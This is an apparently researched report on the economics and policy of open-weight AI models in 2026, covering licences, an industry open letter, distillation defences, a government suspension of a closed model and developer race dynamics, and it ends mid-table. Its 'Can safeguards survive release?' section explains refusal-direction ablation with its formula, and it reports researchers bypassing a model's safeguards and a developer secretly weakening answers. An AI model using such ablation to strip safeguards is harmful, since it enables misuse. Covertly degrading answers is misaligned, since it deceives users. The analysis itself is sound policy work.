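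Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, modelled when states use a risky technology before learning to make it safe. In their model, if the states are only moderately hostile or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state holds back unless it catches up. A wide lead could therefore make both sides safer, even if they were highly hostile, as long as it left the trailing state with little capability. The result does not show that a wide lead is safer against a rival that is both highly hostile and fairly capable, as China might be in a crisis.

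A leading state might also be able to bargain for a rival's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal in which the state that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return, as in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. When being first brings large rewards, such a deal can prevent a race only if the gap between the states is moderate. A state that is just behind may prefer to try for first place, and a leader that is very far ahead may see no reason to share its discoveries.

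## Why do some developers release model weights while others refuse?

Developers tend to release a model's weights when the model trails the best closed ones and they can make money from something else its users need, such as chips or cloud services. Anthropic and OpenAI make money by selling access to their best models, so they would lose far more by releasing them. Each side also says its approach is safer. Published tests suggest that individual releases have so far added little to existing dangers, but the small increases add up, and developers can't take back weights they have released.

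### Giving away a model to sell something else

Economists call two products complements when people use them together, like printers and ink. If printers get cheaper, people buy more printers and more ink. AI models and the chips that run them are complements too, so a company that sells chips or computing power can gain by making good models free.

If only a few companies had good models, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would depend on them for most of its sales. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* points out that open-weight models spread demand among many more businesses. Nvidia also releases its own models, including Nemotron 3 Ultra, which anyone can download. It has 550 billion parameters, mostly weights, which would take up 1,100 gigabytes at the common 16 bits each. Amazon, which hosts the model, says it works best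 in NVFP4, a number format that stores each weight in about four bits and so reduces the total to roughly 275 gigabytes. Nvidia designed NVFP4 for its recent chips, so it sells the hardware that suits the model best.

Amazon, which rents out computing power through its cloud service, AWS, released Ergo, an open-weight coding model with 1.1 trillion parameters, on 1 December 2026. Fried (2026) explains in *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* that Amazon can give the model away and still earn money by running it for customers. Amazon tuned Ergo for the chips it designs, and TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), was unsure how easily customers could initially run it elsewhere.

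Ergo's licence also protects Amazon's income. Businesses may use, alter and redistribute the model for free. But a company that sells access to AI models needs a separate deal with Amazon if its group earns more than $20 million a year, according to International Business Times Australia's *Why Jeff Bezos Is Cheering as Amazon Gives Away Ergo* (2026). So a large rival cloud service cannot offer Ergo without Amazon's agreement.

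Amazon says its customers wanted an American open-weight model. ITWeb's *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* reports that most of the good ones came from China, and that customers worried about security, new regulations and whether the supply would continue. Amazon claims that on tasks from its own businesses, Ergo beat every other open-weight model it tested, as well as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. But Ergo scored 38 on Artificial Analysis' index, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46.6. Amazon also sells access to Claude, so it can earn money whichever model a customer prefers.

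In 2024 Meta had no large cloud business like Microsoft's or Google's to protect when it gave away its Llama models. NZ Herald's *Meta releases open source AI model* compares Meta's plan to Google's use of Android, the phone operating system. If other companies built their products on Llama, Meta would gain influence over the industry's tools and standards. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also disliked the fees and rules Apple imposed on phone apps, and compared closed AI models to them.

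Llama fell behind, and in April 2026 Meta released its successor, Muse Spark, as a closed model. Meta partly returned to open weights in October with Muse Spark Open. AFP's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) reports that a few days earlier, Meta had announced two closed models, Wonder and Wonder Full, which it said rivalled the best versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Meta compared Muse Spark Open with the leading Chinese open-weight models. It therefore withheld the weights of the models it thought could compete at the frontier.

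OpenAI did much the same with gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025. It said the larger one was about as good at reasoning as o4-mini, one of its smaller closed models. Two days later it released GPT-5, a much stronger model that it kept closed. With gpt-oss, OpenAI could reach developers who wanted to run a model on their own machines, without giving them a substitute for its main product. That year, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he regretted the company's earlier opposition to open weights, according to *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times.

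Open weights let Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai reach foreign customers who distrust them. A company that won't send its data to a service in China can run a Chinese model on American servers. News' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026) notes that AWS already offers models from DeepSeek and Moonshot. Customers also supply the computing power, which helps developers that American export controls have left short of chips.

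Price is another attraction. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, according to a congressional report described in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). High bills give customers a strong reason to switch. Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months (Fortune, 2026).

The congressional report calls the spread of these models a Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. The developers may have simpler motives. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company lost little by publishing and that doing so helped it attract talented researchers. He also thought that keeping a model closed would give its developer only a temporary advantage.

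### What a leader would lose

Suppose all models cost the same to run and several hosting companies sell the best open-weight model at cost. A closed developer can then profit only if customers will pay extra for its model. If it released the weights, the hosting companies would sell that model at cost too, and the profit would disappear.

| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Extra price customers will pay, per million tokens | $9 | $0.50 |
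| Tokens sold in a year | 100 trillion | 10 trillion |
| Yearly profit lost by releasing the weights | $900 million | $5 million |

If releasing its weights brought each developer $50 million from chips, cloud services or new customers, the follower would be $45 million better off and the leader $850 million worse off. The follower's release could also lower the leader's prices. If the free model improved so much that customers would pay only $4 extra for the leader's, the leader's profit would fall to $400 million, even if it sold as many tokens as before.

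A leader would also give up much of its secrecy. Anyone with the weights can see the network's size and structure and build another model from it. Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Releasing the weights would also undo the defences against distillation described above, because anyone running the model can see its full reasoning and the probability of every possible next token. The developer could still keep its data and training recipe secret, so a rival would learn less about how to build the next model. A follower has fewer secrets that the leader would want, although other followers might find them useful.

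Finally, a leader that released its weights could no longer withdraw or correct the model. Anthropic was able to take Fable 5 offline within days of its launch in June 2026 only because it had kept the weights. This loss also matters less to a follower if similar models are already free to download, because people would still have access to similar abilities after it withdrew its own model.

If these losses explain who releases weights, developers should become more secretive as they approach the frontier. Meta fits this prediction, but Moonshot does not yet, since it released Kimi K3.1 Pro when it was only about two months behind the closed model it matched.

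### The open letter of July 2026

In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the price. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had considered sanctions against Chinese developers accused of distillation, and that Kimi K3's arrival prompted American companies to defend open weights in an open letter. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is the first version of that letter, dated 24 July. Its 25 signatories included Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Palantir, the French developer Mistral and Hugging Face, which hosts most of the world's open-weight models.

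OpenAI signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) within hours. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* that Google and SpaceX had joined by the end of the weekend. Anthropic did not sign, but by 3 August Microsoft's copy listed more than 270 companies and organisations as signatories, including Amazon.

The signatories ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", give start-ups and researchers more computing power, and invest in shared datasets, tools and tests. They want it to treat distillation as a normal technique and to deal with unlawful copying through narrower legal and commercial measures. They accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of a model after release and others can alter it. But they argue that closed models also fail and that relying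 on a few suppliers is dangerous in itself.

In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) read the letter as an attempt to prevent a ban, and thought worry about one was reasonable after what the government had done to Fable 5. The letter did not commit any company to releasing anything. OpenAI and Google signed it while still selling closed models, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) observed that Anthropic was left to defend a business model all three depended on. According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, OpenAI and Anthropic had both discussed with the administration possible restrictions on Chinese developers. A company's signature is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat its own best model or a Chinese competitor.

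### Amodei's reply

In a reply Anthropic published on 27 July, Dario Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also opposed banning American companies from using Chinese models, because a ban would protect Anthropic from competition without addressing either of his main fears.

His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it to gain military superiority or to repress its people. This danger does not depend on whether weights are open, because such a government could keep its model secret. His second fear is that someone will use a powerful model for a cyberattack or a biological attack, or that the model will have serious alignment problems, meaning its aims differ from what its developers intended. He thinks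 open weights may increase this danger, but attackers are unlikely to be law-abiding American businesses, so a ban on business use would not stop them.

Amodei proposes three measures instead. He would refuse to sell China advanced chips or the equipment for making them, and act against smuggling. He would also crack down on industrial-scale distillation, which he says lets Chinese developers build better models than their chips would otherwise allow. Finally, he would require safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biology and alignment. Weaker models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. Testing would have to be global to work, and Amodei thinks even China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons.

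He agrees with the letter that open weights widen access, give customers more control and increase competition, at least for some uses. He denies that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In August he added that open models only partly solve the problem of concentrated power, because people still need a lot of computing power to train and run them (Fortune (2026)).

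The testing proposal would be much harder on open-weight developers, even though everyone would face the same tests. A closed model could pass with its filters switched on, because its developer controls them. Testers would have to judge an open-weight model by how it behaves after someone has removed its safeguards. Releasing Fable 5's weights, for example, would give everyone Mythos 5, because the two models differ only in their safeguards. Equal tests could therefore ban open weights in practice above some level of capability. Such a ban might be right if the tests showed a serious danger, but much would depend on who set the pass mark.

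The Wall Street Journal reports that some administration officials see Anthropic's warnings as an attempt to hold back competitors before it goes public. Kevin Bryan, who studies innovation at the University of Toronto, told the newspaper that the fears behind the warnings were real and widely shared.

### Can safeguards survive release?

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and someone with the weights can often undo this training cheaply. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, showed one way to do it. By comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, they found a steering vector, v, of the kind described above, which was associated with refusing. If v has length 1 and h is the list of numbers at some layer, they replaced h with

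h − (h · v)v

which removes the part of h that points along v. If h were (3, 4) and v were (0, 1), for example, the result would be (3, 0). They built this change permanently into the weights of 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, and the models mostly stopped refusing while keeping most of their other abilities.

Safeguards last longer if the model never learned the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove texts about biological threats. The models remained poor at the subject even after further training on 300 million tokens of such texts, and the filtering did little harm to their other abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information from a prompt or a search tool. Filtering also suits biology better than cyberattacks, because a model that can find and repair faults in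 software has most of the skills needed to exploit them.

Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because users can modify it, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026). Amodei mentions research on training models in separate modules as another promising approach. But for now, a developer should assume that someone will remove any safeguards it adds after pretraining.

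### Scrutiny, defence and independence

The letter compares open weights to open-source software, which became more secure as thousands of programmers inspected it. The comparison is only partly right, because nobody can read billions of weights and repair a fault the way a programmer can with lines of code. Releasing a corrected model also does not replace the copies people already have.

Open weights still help outside researchers considerably. They can study a model's internal activity, retrain it to see what it has learned, and repeat one another's experiments on exactly the same model. Anthropic secretly weakened some of Fable 5's answers, which a developer cannot do to a copy on someone else's machine. A closed developer could give independent researchers similar access under supervision, but it would choose the researchers and could end their access.

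Whether open weights help defenders depends on how quickly defenders can act on what they learn. If an attacker and a software company find the same flaw on the same day, the company may release a fix within days. A hospital with old equipment may take much longer to install it, and an attacker needs only one exposed target. Defence is harder in biology. Amodei warns that a capable model might help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine would take years even if everything went well. This is a good reason to treat the two dangers differently rather than conclude that open models in general favour attackers or defenders.

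A closed developer can also help defenders without helping everyone else, as Anthropic did when it offered Mythos 5 to selected cyber defenders. But such offers leave out most small companies, and the developer or a government can withdraw them. There is therefore a strong argument for independence, since a business that runs its own copy of a model can keep working if the supplier shuts down its service, raises its prices or becomes a competitor. The business still needs chips, and it depends on the developer for better versions, as Llama users learned when Meta made its next main model closed.

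### How much danger has each release added?

A fair test of a release measures how much it adds to what people could already do with search engines, closed models and earlier open-weight models. OpenAI attempted this before releasing gpt-oss, and Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks, as a well-equipped attacker might. It still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both areas. gpt-oss might have added slightly to what people could already do in biology with open-weight models.

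OpenAI had an interest in a reassuring answer, but its method was far more informative than testing gpt-oss with its safeguards in place. However, comparing a new model with existing open-weight models can miss risk that builds up over several releases. If each release makes the best open-weight model 10% better at some dangerous task, a developer that considers only the latest step could justify every release, even though ten of them would make the best model about 2.6 times as good at that task (1.1^10 ≈ 2.6).

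In recent cybersecurity tests, the AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, was only about four months behind the best closed models on short tasks. If this lag continues, defenders will have only a few months after a new skill appears in a closed model, whose developer can monitor its use, before it appears in an open-weight model that nobody can monitor. These tests measure what models can do, not how many attacks open-weight models have caused or prevented.

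### The American government's position

By December 2026 the Trump administration supported American open-weight models but was looking for ways to limit Chinese ones. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 had encouraged open-weight development. In August 2026 the administration drew up guidelines for testing frontier models before release, under which developers would voluntarily submit closed models with state-of-the-art hacking skills. Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that American open-weight models were exempt. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the government might review open-weight models later if their capabilities jumped.

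The exemption is reasonable while American open-weight models are well behind the frontier. But testing can prevent harm from an open-weight model only if it is done before release, because the government cannot recall the weights afterwards. Officials would therefore have to notice a dangerous jump in the capabilities of a model that its developer had no duty to show them.

The administration's support also has limits. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House left open-weight AI off its August list of 15 technologies critical to national security. In November, though, a White House official told Reuters that the administration had always strongly supported open-weight models. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive during a personal scandal, and Reuters' sources said that Trump and Vice President Vance intervened that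 month to have him reinstated, partly because they saw him as the protector of American open-weight models.

The administration has avoided a general ban on Chinese models. In June it held off adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to its trade blacklist because it wanted to avoid friction with Beijing, although a government panel had approved the step (Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found no such listing by mid-October, but found bans on using Chinese models in government procurement. A November rule made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in foreign data centres. Suppliers now need permission to sell such chips to a data centre that rents Chinese companies computing power equal to more than about 330 of Nvidia's advanced chips,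 according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The rule is close to Amodei's first proposal, and it affects Chinese developers whether or not they release their weights.

In November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, also recommended restricting new uses of Chinese open-weight models in critical infrastructure and national security systems unless independent evaluators had checked the safeguards. That same month, two House committees published the report that Uren describes. They found that 60% of the American requests passing through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many different models, went to open-weight models in August, and that most of those models were Chinese.

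Uren finds the committees vague about how these models endanger the companies that use them, and points out that DoorDash, which they questioned, already treats everything its models produce as untrusted. He is more persuaded by their recommendation that the United States develop its own good open-weight models. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* goes further, arguing that government restrictions now threaten innovation and liberty more than open models threaten security. Neither the commission's advice nor the committees' report is legally binding.

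## How do limits on closed models affect open-weight developers?

Limits on closed models have probably slowed some open-weight developers, while giving customers another reason to use their models. By November 2026, people close to the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot were blaming delays partly on American defences against distillation. Traffic to Chinese models, most of them open-weight, kept growing anyway. But the growth began before a government order took two Claude models offline in June, and low prices probably explain much of it.

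### What open-weight developers use closed models for

Coding agents are the easiest kind of help for closed-model developers to withdraw. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, its contract forbids customers from using Claude to build competing models, and Fable 5 restricts help with frontier development for everyone. But an open-weight developer can use its own model or another developer's as a coding agent. Z.ai did something similar when it tested GLM-5.3's cyberattack skills. According to *GLM-5.3*, a review by the Italian IT company noze, Z.ai ran its own model, not Claude, inside Anthropic's Claude Code.

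Developers also train their models on the answers of closed models, a practice called distillation. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company records and government documents on the practice, according to NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and built 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a team could pay once for the answer to a hard question and then reuse it in training. Closed-model companies limit distillation through contracts, account bans and hiding their models' reasoning. A developer can instead use open-weight models whose licences allow it, or its own strongest model, but the resulting training data may not be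 as good. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely too heavily on distillation will depend on other companies for breakthroughs.

Grading answers takes much less text from the closed model. When Ai2, an American non-profit that develops open models, made its Tülu 3 models in 2024, it had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate answers and trained the models to prefer the better-rated ones. Hiding a closed model's reasoning does little to prevent this, because a grade is a short, visible answer, but a contract that forbids it or closing the developer's account can. Developers can often use a program instead to check answers in mathematics and code, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero, but they need people or another model to grade essays or advice.

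Suppose a developer wants to grade 100,000 answers, and the grader has to read 2,000 tokens for each. Reading those tokens would cost $800 with Claude Opus 5.5 and as little as $30 with DeepSeek's service, at the October prices in The Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026). Experts paid $60 an hour would cost $1 million if they spent ten minutes on each answer. A developer that loses access to a closed model for grading can therefore replace it cheaply, as long as an open-weight model's judgment is good enough.

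Anyone can read published research without an account, so closed developers can limit access to their research only by publishing it later or not at all. Google DeepMind has begun to do this with papers it considers strategic. Open-weight developers still learn from one another's papers. DeepSeek's paper on R1, for example, described a method for training a model to reason that other developers could use. But if the leading developers stop publishing, most of the remaining papers will come from developers that are months behind them.

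### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Screening every user would have been complicated, so Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), all its other models stayed available, so the shutdown was only a partial test of what happens when closed models disappear.

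The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find flaws in software. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws. Alberto's *Fable is Back* quotes Anthropic's examples, which included Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

OpenAI faced a similar obstacle two weeks later. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that on 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies that the government had approved. OpenAI had thought it might need to release the model in stages, but had not expected the government to approve each customer. MLex's *OpenAI announces 'limited preview' of GPT-5.6 at White House's request* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it was limiting the release at the government's request.

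Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked the technique Amazon had found but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The Commerce Department reserved the right to restore the controls. A week later the administration lifted its restrictions on GPT-5.6 too, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

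These restrictions cannot have slowed the development of open-weight models much. Chinese developers already had no authorised access to Claude, and developers elsewhere could still use Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's earlier models. Suppose a developer's research would go 40% faster with Fable 5 than without AI, and 30% faster with Opus 4.8. Losing Fable 5 for 19 days would then set the developer back by the equivalent of 1.9 days of unaided research. The real loss was probably smaller, because Fable 5's safeguards already limited this kind of help.

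The interruption mattered more to customers, who learned that a model they relied on could become unavailable within hours. Oren Michels, head of the start-up Barndoor AI, told Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, that building everything on one frontier model makes a product much less reliable. Haitham Mengad, co-founder of a music start-up, said the episode had made him see open models as an alternative. These comments suggest why some customers might switch, but they don't show how many did.

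### What the usage figures can show

The best public evidence on switching comes from the routing service OpenRouter. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share of usage there fell from 55% in January to 33% in June, according to Dawn. The Dong-A Ilbo reported that Chinese models received about 48% of requests from 5 to 11 October, while the three American companies received 40.3%. Chinese models handled about 53% of all tokens in the week to 22 November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), and roughly two-thirds of traffic by about the start of December, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor*.

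The timing suggests that the June order did not cause the shift, though it may have sped it up. Yicai counted 30 consecutive weeks of Chinese leadership by 22 November, so the run began in the week that ended on 3 May, almost six weeks before the order. The run continued long after Fable 5 returned. Mozilla found that DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests on 3 August, ending Google's 51 weeks in first place.

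Z.ai gave subscribers a new model, GLM-5.2, on 13 June, the day after the order, and released its weights three days later, as Willison noted. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that GLM-5.2 came third on a test of writing business documents, behind Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Someone who moved from Claude to GLM-5.2 that week might have switched because Fable 5 was no longer available, because GLM-5.2 was cheaper, or because it was the first open-weight model good enough for the job.

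Free offers also distort usage figures. Dataconomy reports that promotions in programming tools such as Cline raised the token count of MiniMax's M2.5. Interconnects AI describes how Z.ai got people to try GLM-5.3-Flash by first releasing it on OpenRouter for free under a false name, Ox-Alpha.

The comparison also depends on whether one counts tokens or requests. For 5 to 11 October, World Journal's *中國AI大模型海外周調用量 連續24周超越美國稱冠* gives 87 trillion tokens for Chinese models, more than four times the 19 trillion for American ones, although the two sides were fairly close in requests. The token totals seem to leave out many smaller models, since they add up to only 106 trillion of the 172 trillion tokens OpenRouter handled that week. Developers may also prefer cheap models for long agent tasks, which use many tokens per request. OpenRouter's customers are not typical either, since a company that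 buys only Claude has little reason to go through a service for comparing models. Zhang Hongjiang, who founded a Beijing AI institute, warned that the rankings do not show real market shares.

To isolate the order's effect, a researcher would need daily records for customers who had used Fable 5 before 12 June and for similar customers who had used only other models. If the Fable 5 users moved much more of their work to open-weight models before 1 July than the other customers did, the order would be the likely cause. This comparison would be difficult because Fable 5 had been available for only three days.

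### Slower development or more demand?

A developer that withholds its model from open-weight rivals may expect to slow them down. If so, their releases should come later and lag further behind closed models, especially at companies that relied heavily on closed models' outputs. Critics expect withholding to push users, money and researchers towards open weights. Open-weight developers would then gain customers and revenue after each new restriction, and more companies would start releasing weights.

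Moonshot's Kimi K3 was early evidence against the first prediction. It came out in July, at least six months before many observers, including Dario Amodei, had expected a Chinese model so close to the best American ones, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had already been trying for months to stop Chinese developers from distilling Claude. But it reported the large improvement in its defences only in October, so Kimi K3 is weak evidence of what the stronger defences can do.

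More recent scores look worse for Chinese developers. On Artificial Analysis' index, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The 18-point gap reflects a jump by the leader and recent changes to the index, as well as any slowdown in China. The article says Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, but this forecast combines the effects of distillation defences and chip controls.

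The prediction of more demand has held up better for usage than for revenue. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that companies were already moving to cheaper Chinese models before Kimi K3 appeared. But by October, Chinese developers' foreign revenue had not risen in proportion to usage, according to World Journal.

Prices help explain why. DonanımHaber reports that one DeepSeek model handled 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in a week, at average prices of about $0.0094 per million input tokens and $0.65 per million output tokens. If 95% of the tokens were input, customers paid about $4 million for the week. More than 40 hosting companies offer the model, so DeepSeek received only part of that.

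More users can be a burden when chips are scarce, because serving them takes chips that the developer also needs for training. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported that computing shortages had led MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai to ration their services. Releasing the weights shifts some of these users to other companies' chips, but the developer loses the revenue from them.

In a 2026 survey that Mozilla published with the research firm SlashData, half of the developers used both open and closed models. Open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla attributes to poor tools rather than weak models. If a closed model is withheld, many customers may therefore try an open-weight one but not build their products on it.

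Both predictions could be partly right, with more people using open-weight models that improve more slowly. If the extra demand eventually pays for more research, that research could make up for what developers lose when they can no longer learn from closed models. If it doesn't, and their models fall too far behind, customers may return to closed ones.

### Lost access or lost chips?

Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is the clearest sign that defences against distillation can cause delays. Z.ai had planned to release the model, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. A Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, quotes two unnamed people who said the model was late, one of whom partly blamed better safeguards against distillation. The American rule on overseas data centres took effect only on 19 November, so it is unlikely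 to explain why a model due that month was already late. The same person thought the rule might delay the release further, to early 2027 or later.

The reported effect of limited chip access is larger for Moonshot, which rents much of its training power abroad. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, but it expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses overseas access entirely, according to another unnamed source. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, so this would delay Kimi K4 from about January 2027 to mid-2027 or later. A further source told Reuters that distillation safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, but did not say by how much. The source said Moonshot turned to models from Google and Meta as data from Anthropic and OpenAI became harder to get. Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3 owed its performance to distillation.

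These accounts suggest that losing access has already delayed open-weight developers somewhat and that losing chips could delay them much more. But the accounts come from a few anonymous people, and a company that has fallen behind may prefer to blame American restrictions. Chips were also scarce in April, before the new rule, so the shortage may have contributed to delays that sources attribute to distillation defences.

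The two kinds of limit also reinforce each other. A developer short of chips has more reason to train on another company's answers, because it can then reach a given skill with less computing power. Cutting off both at once could set it back by more than the sum of the two separate delays. Chinese chips only partly relieve the shortage. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT does about 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin chip, according to Tom's Hardware. Alvin Wang Graylin, writing in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, was less worried, and called the shortage "a managed condition rather than a crisis" because Chinese developers had reorganised their work around it. The November rule may have made the shortage harder to manage.

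American open-weight developers offer a rough comparison, since they face similar limits on closed models but can buy chips much more easily. They do not seem to have slowed down. In November Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini, which matched the score of Alibaba's older Qwen 3.8-27B. But if American developers relied less on distillation to begin with, the new defences would hurt them less.

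### Who bears the cost?

A well-funded company can work around many limits by paying experts to write training data, renting more chips for reinforcement learning or buying access from another supplier. It may also break the rules. Moonshot's reported use of Google's models would be an example, since Google's terms also forbid customers to build competing models.

Ai2 and university groups have less money, and some publish their training data. Ai2, for example, releases the data behind its OLMo models, so outsiders could spot answers it had no right to use. A company that publishes only weights can keep such use secret. The bans therefore mostly restrict the developers who obey them, including some of the most open.

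Small groups can use strong Chinese models as teachers and graders when the licences allow it, which reduces the harm from limits on closed models. But relying on Chinese models also exposes these groups to limits aimed at China. If Z.ai and Moonshot release weaker models or release them later, a university in Europe or America will have worse models to build on.

How much limits on closed models harm independent safety researchers depends on what they study. Researchers studying how refusal works inside a neural network are better off with open weights than with an API, but those studying whether Fable 5 deceives its users need access to Fable 5 itself. The June order stopped that work until July. Anthropic and the government could still test the model, so the public became more dependent on the parties with the most at stake in the dispute.

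### Open weights with conditions

Some open-weight developers now restrict their own models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. According to noze, GLM-5.3's licence repeats nearly all of that text but adds a condition for companies that let customers run or fine-tune the model as a service. If such a company and its affiliates earn more than $10 billion in any twelve consecutive months, it must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review covers. Companies that build GLM-5.3 into a product for end users are exempt, as are those that only pass requests to another host.

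The threshold is $10 billion, 500 times the $20 million in Amazon's licence for Ergo, so the condition affects only very large companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Z.ai kept the plain MIT licence for the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. People had downloaded Flash 441,348 times by 2 September, compared with 94,403 times for the main model.

Z.ai had reason to worry about security, and had delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's cyberattack skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But the licence would do little to stop attackers, because the review applies to cloud businesses with $10 billion in revenue, and attackers can download the weights like anyone else. A review might make the largest hosts watch more carefully for misuse. It would also give Z.ai bargaining power, since those hosts could otherwise sell its model without paying it.

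Other developers set different limits. Tencent's Hunyuan licence excludes the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs. Mistral allows commercial use of its Mistral 3 models but requires separate permission for some of its other models. Z.ai's condition is less restrictive for most rivals than closed developers' terms, because its licence lets them retrain GLM-5.3 and build new models from it.

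## Can competing developers share safety work and slow down together?

Competing developers already share some safety work, including tests of each other's models and reports of accidents, but they have not managed to slow down together. In 2026 the heads of several leading companies said they wanted to, and two of the companies then let in outside evaluators, but by December they had announced no common limit on the pace of development. Such a limit could also break competition law, which restricts the exchange of safety findings much less.

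### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger might be that the other project had a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years.

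The trigger is hard to apply because nobody can measure that chance. Two experts who put it at 45% and 55% barely disagree about the technology, yet only the second estimate would require OpenAI to stop competing. The promise also applies only if the rival is likely to succeed before OpenAI does. If OpenAI gave Anthropic a 60% chance and itself 65%, it could keep competing. OpenAI would also have to judge whether the rival was careful and had good values, and it would have a strong commercial reason to decide that the rival didn't qualify.

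It is doubtful whether anyone should still rely on OpenAI's promise to step aside. The charter was still on the company's website on 24 June 2026, but Euronews (2026) reports that the new statement of principles OpenAI published in April does not mention stepping aside. Euronews also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing that the only answer to AGI's "ring of power" is to share the technology broadly. This differs from the charter's approach, because helping a single careful project finish first would leave the power with that project.

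In the same charter, OpenAI expected to publish less of its research over time, for safety and security reasons, and to put more weight on sharing safety, policy and standards research. This approach is much closer to what leading developers now do.

### Why neither developer wants to slow down first

Everyone may be safer if all developers slow down, but a developer that slows down alone may lose out to its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma. The table below gives an example with two developers and invented payoffs, which combine profit and safety.

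| | B slows down | B races |
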